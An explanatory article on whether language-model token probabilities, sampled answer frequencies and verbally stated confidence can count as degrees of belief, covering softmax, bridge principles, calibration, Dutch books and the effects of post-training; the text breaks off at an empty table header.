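# Token probabilities and stated probabilities in language models

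## What a token probability is and what a credence is

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is after any stretch of text. Chatbots build their answers by drawing one word after another from those probabilities. The answers can also state probabilities, so one model can attach two different numbers to the same question. For example, if a user asks "Will it rain tomorrow?" and requests a one-word answer, the network might compute 60% for "Yes" and 40% for "No" before answering. If the user then asks how likely rain is, the model might write "70%".

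The 60% is the probability of a word, and the 70% is text the model produced by drawing words one at a time from such probabilities. Both look like the model's confidence in rain, and researchers use both that way. Whether either is a degree of belief matters for applying decision theory to these systems, because the theory describes an agent by the probabilities it assigns to states of the world and the value it places on outcomes.

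### Probabilities over text

The units of the computation are tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a numerical ID. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the steps. The network turns each ID into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer blocks, which refine them according to how the tokens in the text relate to one another. A final linear layer outputs one real number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. Logits can be negative and can sum to anything, so one more step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

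$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N$ is the vocabulary size, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user can change. The exponential makes every term positive and preserves the ranking of the tokens. Dividing by the sum of the terms makes them add up to 1, which gives the next-token distribution.

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through a toy example with a four-word vocabulary and the text "So long and thanks for".

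| Next token | Logit | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The logits are the same in every column. Quoting a token's probability therefore means choosing a temperature, usually 1, which Keeling and Street regard as the least arbitrary choice because developers typically use it in training.

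Training also determines what the probability estimates. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over an enormous body of text. A pretrained model's 60% on "Yes" is therefore an estimate of how a text like this one continues, and it concerns the weather only as far as the text does. Developers then usually put the model through post-training, which is further training on instructions with suitable responses and on people's preferences between outputs. Post-training changes the weights and can change the probabilities, so a finished chatbot's 60% is less clearly a forecast of text.

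Probabilities for single tokens yield probabilities for whole strings through the chain rule:

$$P(w_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

The probability of a sequence of tokens is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. Jurafsky and Martin use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* as an example. If the model gives 0.9 to "Charles" and 0.95 to "Darwin" after "Charles", the answer "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.855. These products shrink quickly as sequences get longer, so software works with logarithms. Keeling and Street calculate that fifty tokens at 0.8 each give a product of about 0.000014.

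String probabilities of this kind cannot fail to add up. After "Charles", the softmax spreads exactly 1 over the vocabulary, so the probabilities of "Charles Darwin", "Charles Dickens" and every other continuation of "Charles" must sum to the 0.9 on "Charles" itself:

$$\sum_{t} P(\text{Charles},\, t) = P(\text{Charles}) \sum_{t} P(t \mid \text{Charles}) = P(\text{Charles})$$

It follows that a longer string is never more probable than its own beginning.

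The probabilities of all finite strings can sum to less than 1. A text ends when the model generates a special end token, and a model could put some probability on never generating it. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls a model "tight" if it gives zero probability to the set of infinite strings. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that many popular model families are tight. Even if a model isn't tight, its probabilities are still additive once you count the infinite strings too.

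The softmax and the chain rule guarantee this coherence whatever the logits are, so even a network with random weights has it. The guarantee holds only for strings that follow one fixed text. The network processes "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" separately, so nothing in the arithmetic forces "Yes" to have probability 40% after the second question when it has 60% after the first.

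### Degrees of belief

In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. A person who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain. Credences attach to propositions, and a proposition can be thought of as the set of possibilities in which it is true. "It will rain" and "Rain will fall" are different strings that express the same proposition. Deriving a credence from token probabilities therefore requires a further rule, called a bridge principle, and Keeling and Street find fault with each of the obvious candidates.

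Theorists also disagree about what a credence is. Mentalists take credences to be real psychological states that, together with desires or utilities, cause behaviour. Behaviourists take them to be a mathematical summary of an agent's preferences. If the preferences are orderly enough, one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility relative to some set of probabilities, and those probabilities are the credences. Keeling and Street interpret scientists who attribute credences to language models as meaning the mentalist kind. Attributing the behaviourist kind would require evidence about choices, whereas the usual evidence is reported confidence and tallies of answers.

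On either view, most Bayesians hold that credences ought to satisfy the axioms of probability. The axioms require that no credence is negative and that the credence in the whole set of possibilities is 1. They also require additivity, which means that if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the two credences. For example, if someone has a credence of 0.3 in rain with wind tomorrow, 0.3 in rain without wind, 0.1 in wind without rain and 0.3 in neither, then by additivity their credence should be 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in wind.

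The conjunction rule follows directly. Rain splits into rain with wind and rain without wind, so

$$Cr(A) = Cr(A \wedge B) + Cr(A \wedge \neg B) \geq Cr(A \wedge B)$$

since the last term cannot be negative. Anyone who thinks "rain and wind" more likely than "rain" has made a conjunction error.

### Coherence, calibration and a sure loss

Credences are coherent if they satisfy the probability axioms. A forecaster is calibrated if their credences match how often propositions turn out true, so that 80% of the propositions they give 80% are true. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) uses a fair coin to show that credences can be coherent without being accurate. Someone who gives 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails is coherent, but over many tosses heads will come up about half the time.

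Conversely, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give probabilities for rain and no rain that don't sum to 1, though an example takes more contriving. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain on ten days, and 0.5 to rain and 0.3 to no rain on another ten. It rains on seven days in each group. The ten forecasts of 0.7 come true seven times, and the ten forecasts of 0.3 come true three times. The twenty forecasts of 0.5 come true ten times, on three dry days in the first group and seven wet days in the second. Each probability matches how often the forecasts came true, but the two probabilities for a single day sum to 1.2 in the first group and 0.8 in the second.

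Calibration can miss incoherence because it pools different events that were given the same probability. Zhu and Griffiths point out that judgments matching the true frequency of every event must be coherent, and they cite a proof that for any incoherent set of judgments, some coherent set is closer to the true frequencies. An incoherent set can therefore always be improved, even when its calibration score shows no error. They found that the probabilities stated by four language models were often incoherent.

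The traditional argument against incoherent credences uses a Dutch book, which Hajek defines as a set of bets bought or sold at prices that guarantee a net loss. The argument treats a credence as a fair price, so an agent with a credence of 0.35 in rain should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.35, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Suppose the agent also has a credence of 0.55 in no rain, and a bookmaker buys a ticket on each outcome from the agent for a total of 0.90. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent owes 1 and loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. If the two prices summed to more than 1, the bookmaker would sell the tickets to the agent instead.

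The same can happen with other violations. Christensen (1996) gives the example of a person who believes P more strongly than "P or Q", a close relative of the conjunction error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that prices that break the axioms always allow such a book, and that a converse theorem shows prices that obey them never do, given suitable limits on the bets.

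People disagree about how much this proves. An agent can decline to bet, and a person who hates gambling may turn down a ticket they consider cheap. A bookmaker who took the opposite side of each bet would also give the incoherent agent a sure gain. A language model loses no money by writing "35%" and "55%", so in its case the Dutch book is best read as showing that the two numbers cannot both be fair prices for a pair of tickets of which exactly one will pay.

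### Priors and predictions

The axioms govern credences at one moment. A second rule, conditionalization, governs how they change. On learning evidence E, an agent drops every possibility incompatible with E to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1 again, which gives the new credence

$$Cr'(X) = \frac{Cr(X \wedge E)}{Cr(E)}$$

The credences held before learning E are the prior, and those held afterwards are the posterior. The posterior after one piece of evidence is the prior for the next. The axioms put few constraints on the prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, after seeing a hundred black ravens, one coherent agent will expect the next raven to be black, while another with a different prior will not.

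A predictive distribution gives probabilities for the next observation. To get it, the agent takes the probability of the observation under each hypothesis and averages, weighting each hypothesis by its current credence:

$$P(E) = \sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\, P(H_j)$$

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two hypotheses about the season, that the daily chance of rain is 0.8 and that it is 0.2. The agent's predictive probability of rain is 0.5. If it rains, the agent's credence in the first hypothesis rises to (0.5 × 0.8)/0.5 = 0.8, and the predictive probability of rain the next day becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

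A next-token distribution resembles a predictive distribution in form, but whether a network does anything equivalent to averaging over hypotheses is an empirical question. By the chain rule, the probability of a token given a prompt equals the probability of the prompt followed by the token, divided by the probability of the prompt. This is conditionalization applied to strings, which discards every string that doesn't begin with the prompt and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The evidence is only that the text has occurred, which is weaker than learning that the text is true.

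Every probability read from a chatbot is conditional on the text that came before it. Jurafsky and Martin describe the system prompt, an opening instruction that the software silently places before the user's words; the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 runs to 1,700 words. The 60% on "Yes" is therefore conditional on such an instruction and on the exact wording of the question. With no prompt at all, not even the question, a model gives only probabilities for how a document might begin, so removing the prompt does not reveal a purer probability of rain.

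### What researchers measure

Studies of model confidence work with three quantities. The first is the probability of an answer, whether "Yes" or something longer, computed from the model's next-token distributions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several versions, including the probability of one token, the likelihood of the whole answer, and that likelihood adjusted for length so that long answers aren't penalized. The second is the stated probability, which much of the literature calls verbalized confidence. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) asks the model for only a number from 0 to 100 and averages the replies over several runs. The third is the sampled frequency, which is how often the model gives an answer when asked the same question many times. If 95 out of 100 runs name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the estimate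 is 95%.

All three depend on the same network, and sampled frequency is closely tied to the next-token distribution. With one-token answers and temperature 1, a hundred runs of the rain question should return "Yes" about sixty times. At temperature 0.5 the 60/40 split becomes roughly 69/31, and near temperature 0 almost every run returns "Yes". Common settings that discard unlikely tokens before each draw also shift the frequency. If the model writes out reasoning before it answers, that reasoning varies between runs, so the frequency of "Yes" may differ from its probability immediately after the question.

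The choice among the three is partly practical. Many companies do not publish their models' token probabilities, so outside researchers must sample answers or ask the model for a number. Some methods combine them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes one that stops the model just after it writes "0." in a confidence statement, reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow, and uses them to take a weighted average of the midpoints of the corresponding ranges. If "7" has probability 0.6 and "6" has 0.4, the result is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.71.

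## Reading a credence off next-token probabilities

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "Yes" after the question "Will it rain tomorrow?" Treating that number as 55% confidence in rain assumes that the probability of the word matches the model's probability for the event, and that "Yes" covers every way the model could have affirmed that it will rain. Neither assumption holds in general. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer does much to fix the second problem, but the first is harder to fix.

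### What log loss rewards

Log loss, the pretraining penalty, rewards good forecasts of text rather than true statements. Suppose that in the training text, 70 of every 100 sentences beginning "I flipped a coin and it landed on" continue with "heads" and the other 30 with "tails". If the network puts probability $q$ on "heads" and the rest on "tails", its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

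The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. At $q = 0.5$, the correct probability for a fair coin, it is 0.69. Training therefore moves the network's prediction away from the correct probability and towards how often people write that outcome.

*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that people who imagine a series of coin flips usually start with heads. The share is 87% if the instructions mention heads first and 67% if they mention tails first. Language models started with heads even more often, in over 94% of the sequences they generated.

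Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured models' initial preference for heads or tails directly from next-token probabilities, as a starting point for testing Bayesian updating. They used 50 variants of the "I flipped a coin" prompt, took the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", and rescaled the pair to sum to 1. Every model they tested gave heads the higher probability. They then added a sentence giving the coin's bias, such as that it lands on heads 20% of the time. Base models, which have had only pretraining, still put roughly 60–80% on heads whatever bias was stated.

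*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains why one should expect this. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time. A network that forecasts text should give "heads" whatever share it has in sentences like the prompt, which depends on both the coin's bias and the writers' habits. A model rewarded in training for guessing unseen flips correctly should say "heads" every time, so the word's probability should be 1. Only a model that reports the chance of heads should produce the number 0.6. The text forecast matches the coin only if the training text consists of faithful reports of flips, and people don't write that way. The paper also cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

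In some texts, though, such as a quiz book with an answer key, what comes next is usually true. Log loss on such text pushes the probabilities towards the truth, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose that on questions where a network puts 0.7 on its favourite answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. If all other answers are grouped together, the average log loss is 0.696. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 on all those questions would reduce the loss to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, with only partial proof, that pretraining has already made every adjustment that is easy to learn. If so, a base model should be calibrated on question-and-answer text without being trained for calibration.

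### Three bridge principles

Even on text of that kind, someone has to decide which tokens count towards which proposition. Keeling and Street set out three bridge principles for doing this and reject all of them. Let $s_X$ be a prompt that asks the model to affirm or deny a proposition $X$. The simple principle takes the probability of one token:

$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

The additive principle sums over the set $C_{\text{Yes}}$ of all tokens that mean the same as "Yes":

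$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

The normalised principle divides that sum by the total probability of all affirming and denying tokens:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

Suppose that after "Will it rain tomorrow?" the network assigns probability 0.55 to "Yes", 0.05 to "yeah", 0.20 to "No", 0.12 to "probably" and 0.08 to all other tokens together. The three principles give three different credences in rain.

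| Principle | Calculation | Credence in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Additive | 0.55 + 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Normalised | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) | 0.75 |

The simple principle arbitrarily leaves out "yeah". The additive principle includes it, but then affirmation gets 0.60 and denial 0.20, which sum to only 0.80. Part of the remainder goes to tokens unrelated to the question, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke". The normalised principle discards the remainder and divides both figures by 0.80, so affirmation gets 0.75 and denial 0.25.

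Normalising guarantees that credences sum to 1 within a single question, but not across two. If the same model is asked "Will it stay dry tomorrow?", it might give 0.36 to the affirming tokens, 0.44 to the denying tokens and 0.20 to everything else. The normalised credence in a dry day is then 0.36/0.80 = 0.45. Tomorrow will be either rainy or dry, yet the two credences sum to 1.20, even though each next-token distribution sums to 1.

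Under the additive principle, the same answers give 0.60 and 0.36, which sum to 0.96. This looks much better, but only because hedges and stray words happened to take up a fifth of the probability each time.

### Hedges, paraphrases and best guesses

Keeling and Street object to the normalised principle because of words like "probably". The reason for dropping "triangle" is that it expresses no attitude towards rain. "Probably", "unlikely", "perhaps" and "unsure" do express one, so the same reasoning doesn't justify dropping them. It isn't clear how to include them either, because "probably" has a probability of 0.12 and also conveys a degree of confidence, perhaps 0.7, and no obvious rule combines the two. If "probably" counts as a full yes, the credence in rain is 0.72/0.92 = 0.78. If it counts as half a yes, the credence is 0.66/0.92 = 0.72. The difference is small here because "probably"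 has only 0.12, but it would be large for a model that hedges most of its answers.

They also object that models can give "Yes" different probabilities after equivalent questions, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight ...", so basing a bridge principle on one of them is arbitrary. The effect can be very large. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, the chance that a sequence from Qwen started with heads was 0.474 when the instructions mentioned heads first and 0.912 when they mentioned tails first. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) described a weighted coin to Llama-3.1 in four equivalent ways. Descriptions that gave the probabilities of both outcomes produced better-calibrated samples than the others, but all four left a noticeable bias.

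Wagner and Abend's point about guessing is more damaging, because it would survive a perfect list of synonyms and a perfectly neutral question. In Wagner and Abend's analysis, the probability of an answer depends on what the answerer believes and on how the answerer turns beliefs into words:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_f p(f \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(f(b) = y)$$

Here $b$ is the answerer's belief and each $f$ is a way of turning a belief into an answer. Suppose everyone who answers the rain question has a credence of 0.75 in rain. Half of them always give the likelier answer, and the other half say "Yes" at random 75% of the time. A network that perfectly predicts how often each answer is given will put 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 on "Yes", although no one has that credence. Barring coincidence, the token probability equals the credence only if everyone says "Yes" with a probability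 equal to their credence, and a person who wants to be right has no reason to do that.

### Pooling answers by meaning

The synonym problem gets worse when answers are longer than one word. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" the higher probability if the other option is written "U.S. of A."

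One remedy is to divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{lead-in})}$$

Dividing by a phrase's probability after the lead-in cancels out the phrase's rarity. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on one set of common-sense questions and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions. It lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage. The score is useful for ranking options, but it isn't a credence, because it can exceed 1. If the probability of "whirlpool bath" rises from 0.00001 after the lead-in to 0.001 after the question, its score is 100.

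A follow-up, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), shows that competition between wordings cannot change which option wins if the probability on strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the rain example, 0.25 lies outside "Yes" and "No" and the gap between them is 0.35, so "Yes" wins however one assigns the rest. But the probability of affirmation could still be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80. Researchers can therefore often ignore the wording problem if they need only the model's answer, but not if they need a credence.

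The direct solution is to extend the additive principle to whole answers. One samples many answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and adds up the frequencies in each group. Suppose ten sampled answers to "What is the capital of France?" are "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, and "The capital of France is Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin" once each. The most common string has an estimated probability of only 0.4, but the group of answers naming Paris has 0.8.

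Semantic entropy, which Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, trace to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest form it is

$$H = -\sum_k P(C_k) \ln P(C_k)$$

where $C_k$ is the $k$-th group. The five strings in the example have an entropy of 1.42, and the three groups have 0.64. Semantic entropy summarises doubt about the whole question, so the figure to compare with a credence in Paris is the group's 0.8.

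Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether such group probabilities are calibrated. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 from models of up to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Five solved examples preceded each question. They usually had another language model judge which answers meant the same. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. This is the best evidence that a token-based number can behave like a credence. But the test conditions were favourable, because the solved examples indicate that the text ahead is a correct answer.

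Pooling also assumes that each answer belongs to one group. Wagner and Abend ask where "probably heads" should go, which is the hedging objection again. They also point out that a longer answer may describe several events at once.

### Averaging over paraphrases and checking answers

One could extend pooling from answers to questions by asking many paraphrases and averaging. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), sampling over paraphrases barely improved the calibration of the Llama 2 base model, which suggests that it was already well calibrated on each paraphrase. The chat version was consistently more sensitive to wording, so a credence read from one phrasing is less reliable in chat models, which are the kind people use, than in base models.

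The result of averaging over paraphrases depends on which paraphrases are included. If they include the opposite question, the rain example gives the average of 0.75 and 1 − 0.45, which is 0.65. The same procedure gives 0.35 for a dry day, so the two probabilities now sum to 1. But the averages would sum to 1 whatever the original answers were, so this coherence is no evidence that the network had a credence of 0.65.

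Another fix is to show the model an answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "True" as the confidence in the answer. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2022, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists it as P(True) among the common methods that use token probabilities. This method avoids much of the competition between wordings, because the model judges "U.S. of A." and "USA" separately instead of splitting probability between them.

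The verdict is still a token, so the method amounts to the simple bridge principle with "True" in place of "Yes", and the objections about paraphrase and best guesses still apply. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. A credence in a proposition shouldn't depend on who stated it, unless the speaker's identity is evidence about whether it is true.

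### Counting repeated answers

Sampled frequency can estimate the probability of an answer of any length. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proves that the share of independent runs giving an answer is an unbiased and consistent estimate of the model's probability of giving it. The share is right on average and approaches the true value as the number of runs grows. With 100 runs and a true value of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.05.

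Small samples give much coarser estimates. Merdjanovska and colleagues sampled four answers per item from Qwen3-32B, so an answer's frequency could only be a multiple of 0.25. They scored five methods by how well accuracy rises as one discards the least confident answers. With a calculation suited to coarse scores, sampling came last at 0.683, while the probability of the answer token scored 0.723.

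Temperature shifts the frequency here as it did for the 60/40 split, and a temperature of 0.5 raises the normalised credence from 0.75 to 0.88. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold $p$. With $p = 0.7$, only "Yes" and "No" remain, and "Yes" appears in 73% of runs. With $p = 0.5$, only "Yes" remains, so it appears in every run. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens, and with $k = 2$ "Yes" again appears in 73% of runs.

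Keeling and Street suggest pairing temperature 1 with $p = 1$, so that every token can be sampled. But they find no mechanism that guarantees the spread of a model's answers would reflect its credences. The proof about repeated runs doesn't provide one either. It shows that an answer's frequency converges on the model's probability of writing it, and equates that with the probability that the answer is correct only where the spread of answers reflects the model's uncertainty. Wagner and Abend's guessing argument is a reason to doubt that this condition holds.

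### After written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the answer token's probability means. Once the text contains "a front arrives overnight, so it will rain tomorrow", the next-token distribution after "Answer:" puts nearly everything on "Yes". The network is forecasting how that text ends, and the text has already given the answer. To get the probability of "Yes" given only the question, one has to average over all the chains the model might have written, as Li and colleagues set out:

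$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{chains}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{chain}, \text{question}) \, P(\text{chain} \mid \text{question})$$

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 after the three-quarters of possible chains of thought that conclude it will rain, and 0.02 after the rest, which conclude it will stay dry. The average is 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.02 ≈ 0.75. Someone who reads the token's probability after a single chain sees either 0.99 or 0.02, not the average.

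There are far too many chains to sum over, but sampling whole answers and counting them approximates the average. Li and colleagues compared the two readings on nine instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. To calculate expected calibration error, they sorted answers into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps weighted by bin size. They balanced each test set so that half the answers were right, so a method that gave full confidence to every answer would have an error of 50%.

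| Test set | Answer probability after one chain | Agreement among five sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.4% | 28.9% |
| MATH (advanced mathematics) | 43.7% | 15.8% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 38.1% | 31.6% |

On GSM8K, the reading after one chain was thus almost as bad as being certain of every answer. Agreement among five answers did better on all three sets, though an error of 29% or 32% is still large.

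*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found the same inflation in models that take images as well as text. As a reasoning trace went on, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. It also rose with the number of times the answer appeared in the trace. The rise therefore reflects the model's commitment to an answer more than the reasons to believe it.

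Some researchers read the probability before the reasoning ends. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) cut off the reasoning of Gemini 3 Flash and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at 95% of its length and asked for a one-token answer there, since the final answer's probabilities can be "heavily saturated". The earlier probabilities have more room to vary, but they still depend on one chain of reasoning. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about an answer given one line of reasoning. A model's credence in rain before it has written anything corresponds to uncertainty about the question.

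Even a perfect average over chains might not be a good credence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned in writing. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a small plurality of the chains reached it. A model might reach the right total in 20 of 50 chains and scatter the other 30 over many wrong totals. The frequency of 0.4 reflects how often chains make mistakes, and is far too low as a probability that the answer is correct.

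Their theory explains this. Pretraining can correct the probability of an answer only if the network can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word, which it usually can't do for a problem that needs several steps. They tested this by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of answers from the question alone. The base models for which the add-on predicted best were also the best calibrated.

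### What post-training changes

All of this treats the next-token distribution as a forecast of text, and post-training weakens that interpretation. The usual reference is OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites it for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

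Later measurements are consistent with this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised expected calibration error by 13.1%. Putting the question in the finished products' chat format added another 2.74%. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) followed the OLMo-2 family through its whole training and measured the total variation distance between the model's samples and a target distribution. Always answering "heads" for a fair coin would give a distance of 0.5.

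| Training stage of OLMo-2 | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.236 |
| Supervised instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

The base model was already an unreliable sampler, and every stage made it worse. More pretraining on code did not make a different model worse at sampling.

The evidence conflicts on which stage of tuning causes miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one with both supervised tuning and preference optimisation was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the one with only supervised tuning were better calibrated. They had predicted this because supervised tuning still uses log loss and preference optimisation does not. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025)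 found that supervised tuning alone made models visibly overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, whichever instruction data they were trained on. It attributes this to log loss calibrating a model only for text like its training data, which exam questions are not. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which predicts calibration only on familiar kinds of text. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty in each correct token, reduced calibration error for every combination of model and instruction data in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), with little loss of accuracy.

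Wagner and Abend think "miscalibration" is the wrong word for models trained with reinforcement learning. The reward is given for single outputs, so a model maximises it by putting all its probability on the best one, and only a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained distribution keeps it from doing so. A model trained this way should put nearly all its probability on its best guess even when that guess has a 60% chance of being right. They call it a category error to expect the model's probability for an answer to match the answer's chance of being right. Benchmarks encourage the same behaviour, since most of them score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. If this is right, post-trained models' token probabilities are poor evidence of what they believe, so the overconfidence in these studies doesn't show that their beliefs are overconfident.

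Post-training does not harm every reading. Gupta and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models responded more to a stated coin bias than base models did, especially when the coin always or never landed heads. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026), samples from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature 1 followed a bell curve more closely when the model reasoned first. Token probabilities also keep some information about which answers are right. On four classification tasks, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's answer token had a higher probability for a right answer than for a wrong one 62% of the time, where chance is about 50%.

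## How a model produces a probability in words

If a user asks "How likely is rain tomorrow, from 0 to 100?", the model replies with a number such as 90, so nobody has to decide whether words like "yeah" or "probably" count as a yes. But the model samples the 90 from a next-token distribution, as it does any other token. That distribution depends on the question and on any reasoning the model writes first, and the user sees only the sampled number.

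### The distribution behind the number

Suppose the network puts 0.6 on "90", 0.3 on "80" and 0.1 on "50". At temperature 1 the user sees 90 in about six runs out of ten, and near temperature 0 they see it every time. The expected value uses all three numbers:

$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 50 = 83$$

The model never prints 83, but the average of its answers over many runs at temperature 1 approaches 83, and anyone who can see the token probabilities can compute that number from a single run.

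Many models write numbers one digit at a time, which makes the calculation harder. Merdjanovska and colleagues take the expected value of each digit and add the two:

$$E = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \, P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, P(x_2 = d)$$

Here $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit. The formula is approximate because the distribution for the units digit depends on which tens digit the model wrote. For example, the tens digit might be 9 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4. After a 9, the units digit is equally likely to be 0 or 5, and after an 8 it is 0 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. The exact expected value is 0.6 × 92.5 + 0.4 × 81 = 87.9, while the formula gives 88.5 if the model wrote a 9 and 87 if it wrote an 8. Computing the exact value requires running the network once for each possible tens digit, and the error is small because the tens digit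 contributes most of the total.

The numbers that users see omit much of the variation in these distributions. On SST-2, a test of judging whether film reviews are positive, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. The expected values took 630 different values on the same test, and they ranked answers better. Reaching 98% accuracy by discarding the least confident answers required discarding 39.7% of all answers when they were ranked by stated number, and 28.1% when they were ranked by expected value. But the expected values were just as overconfident, with a calibration error over four tests of 0.234, compared with 0.235 for the stated numbers.

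An expected value of 83 is still a fact about what the model would write, so the doubts about inferring a credence from the probability of "Yes" apply here too.

### Bunching on round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions covered general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

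| Model | Most frequent rating | Its share of ratings | Share of the top three ratings | Different ratings used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
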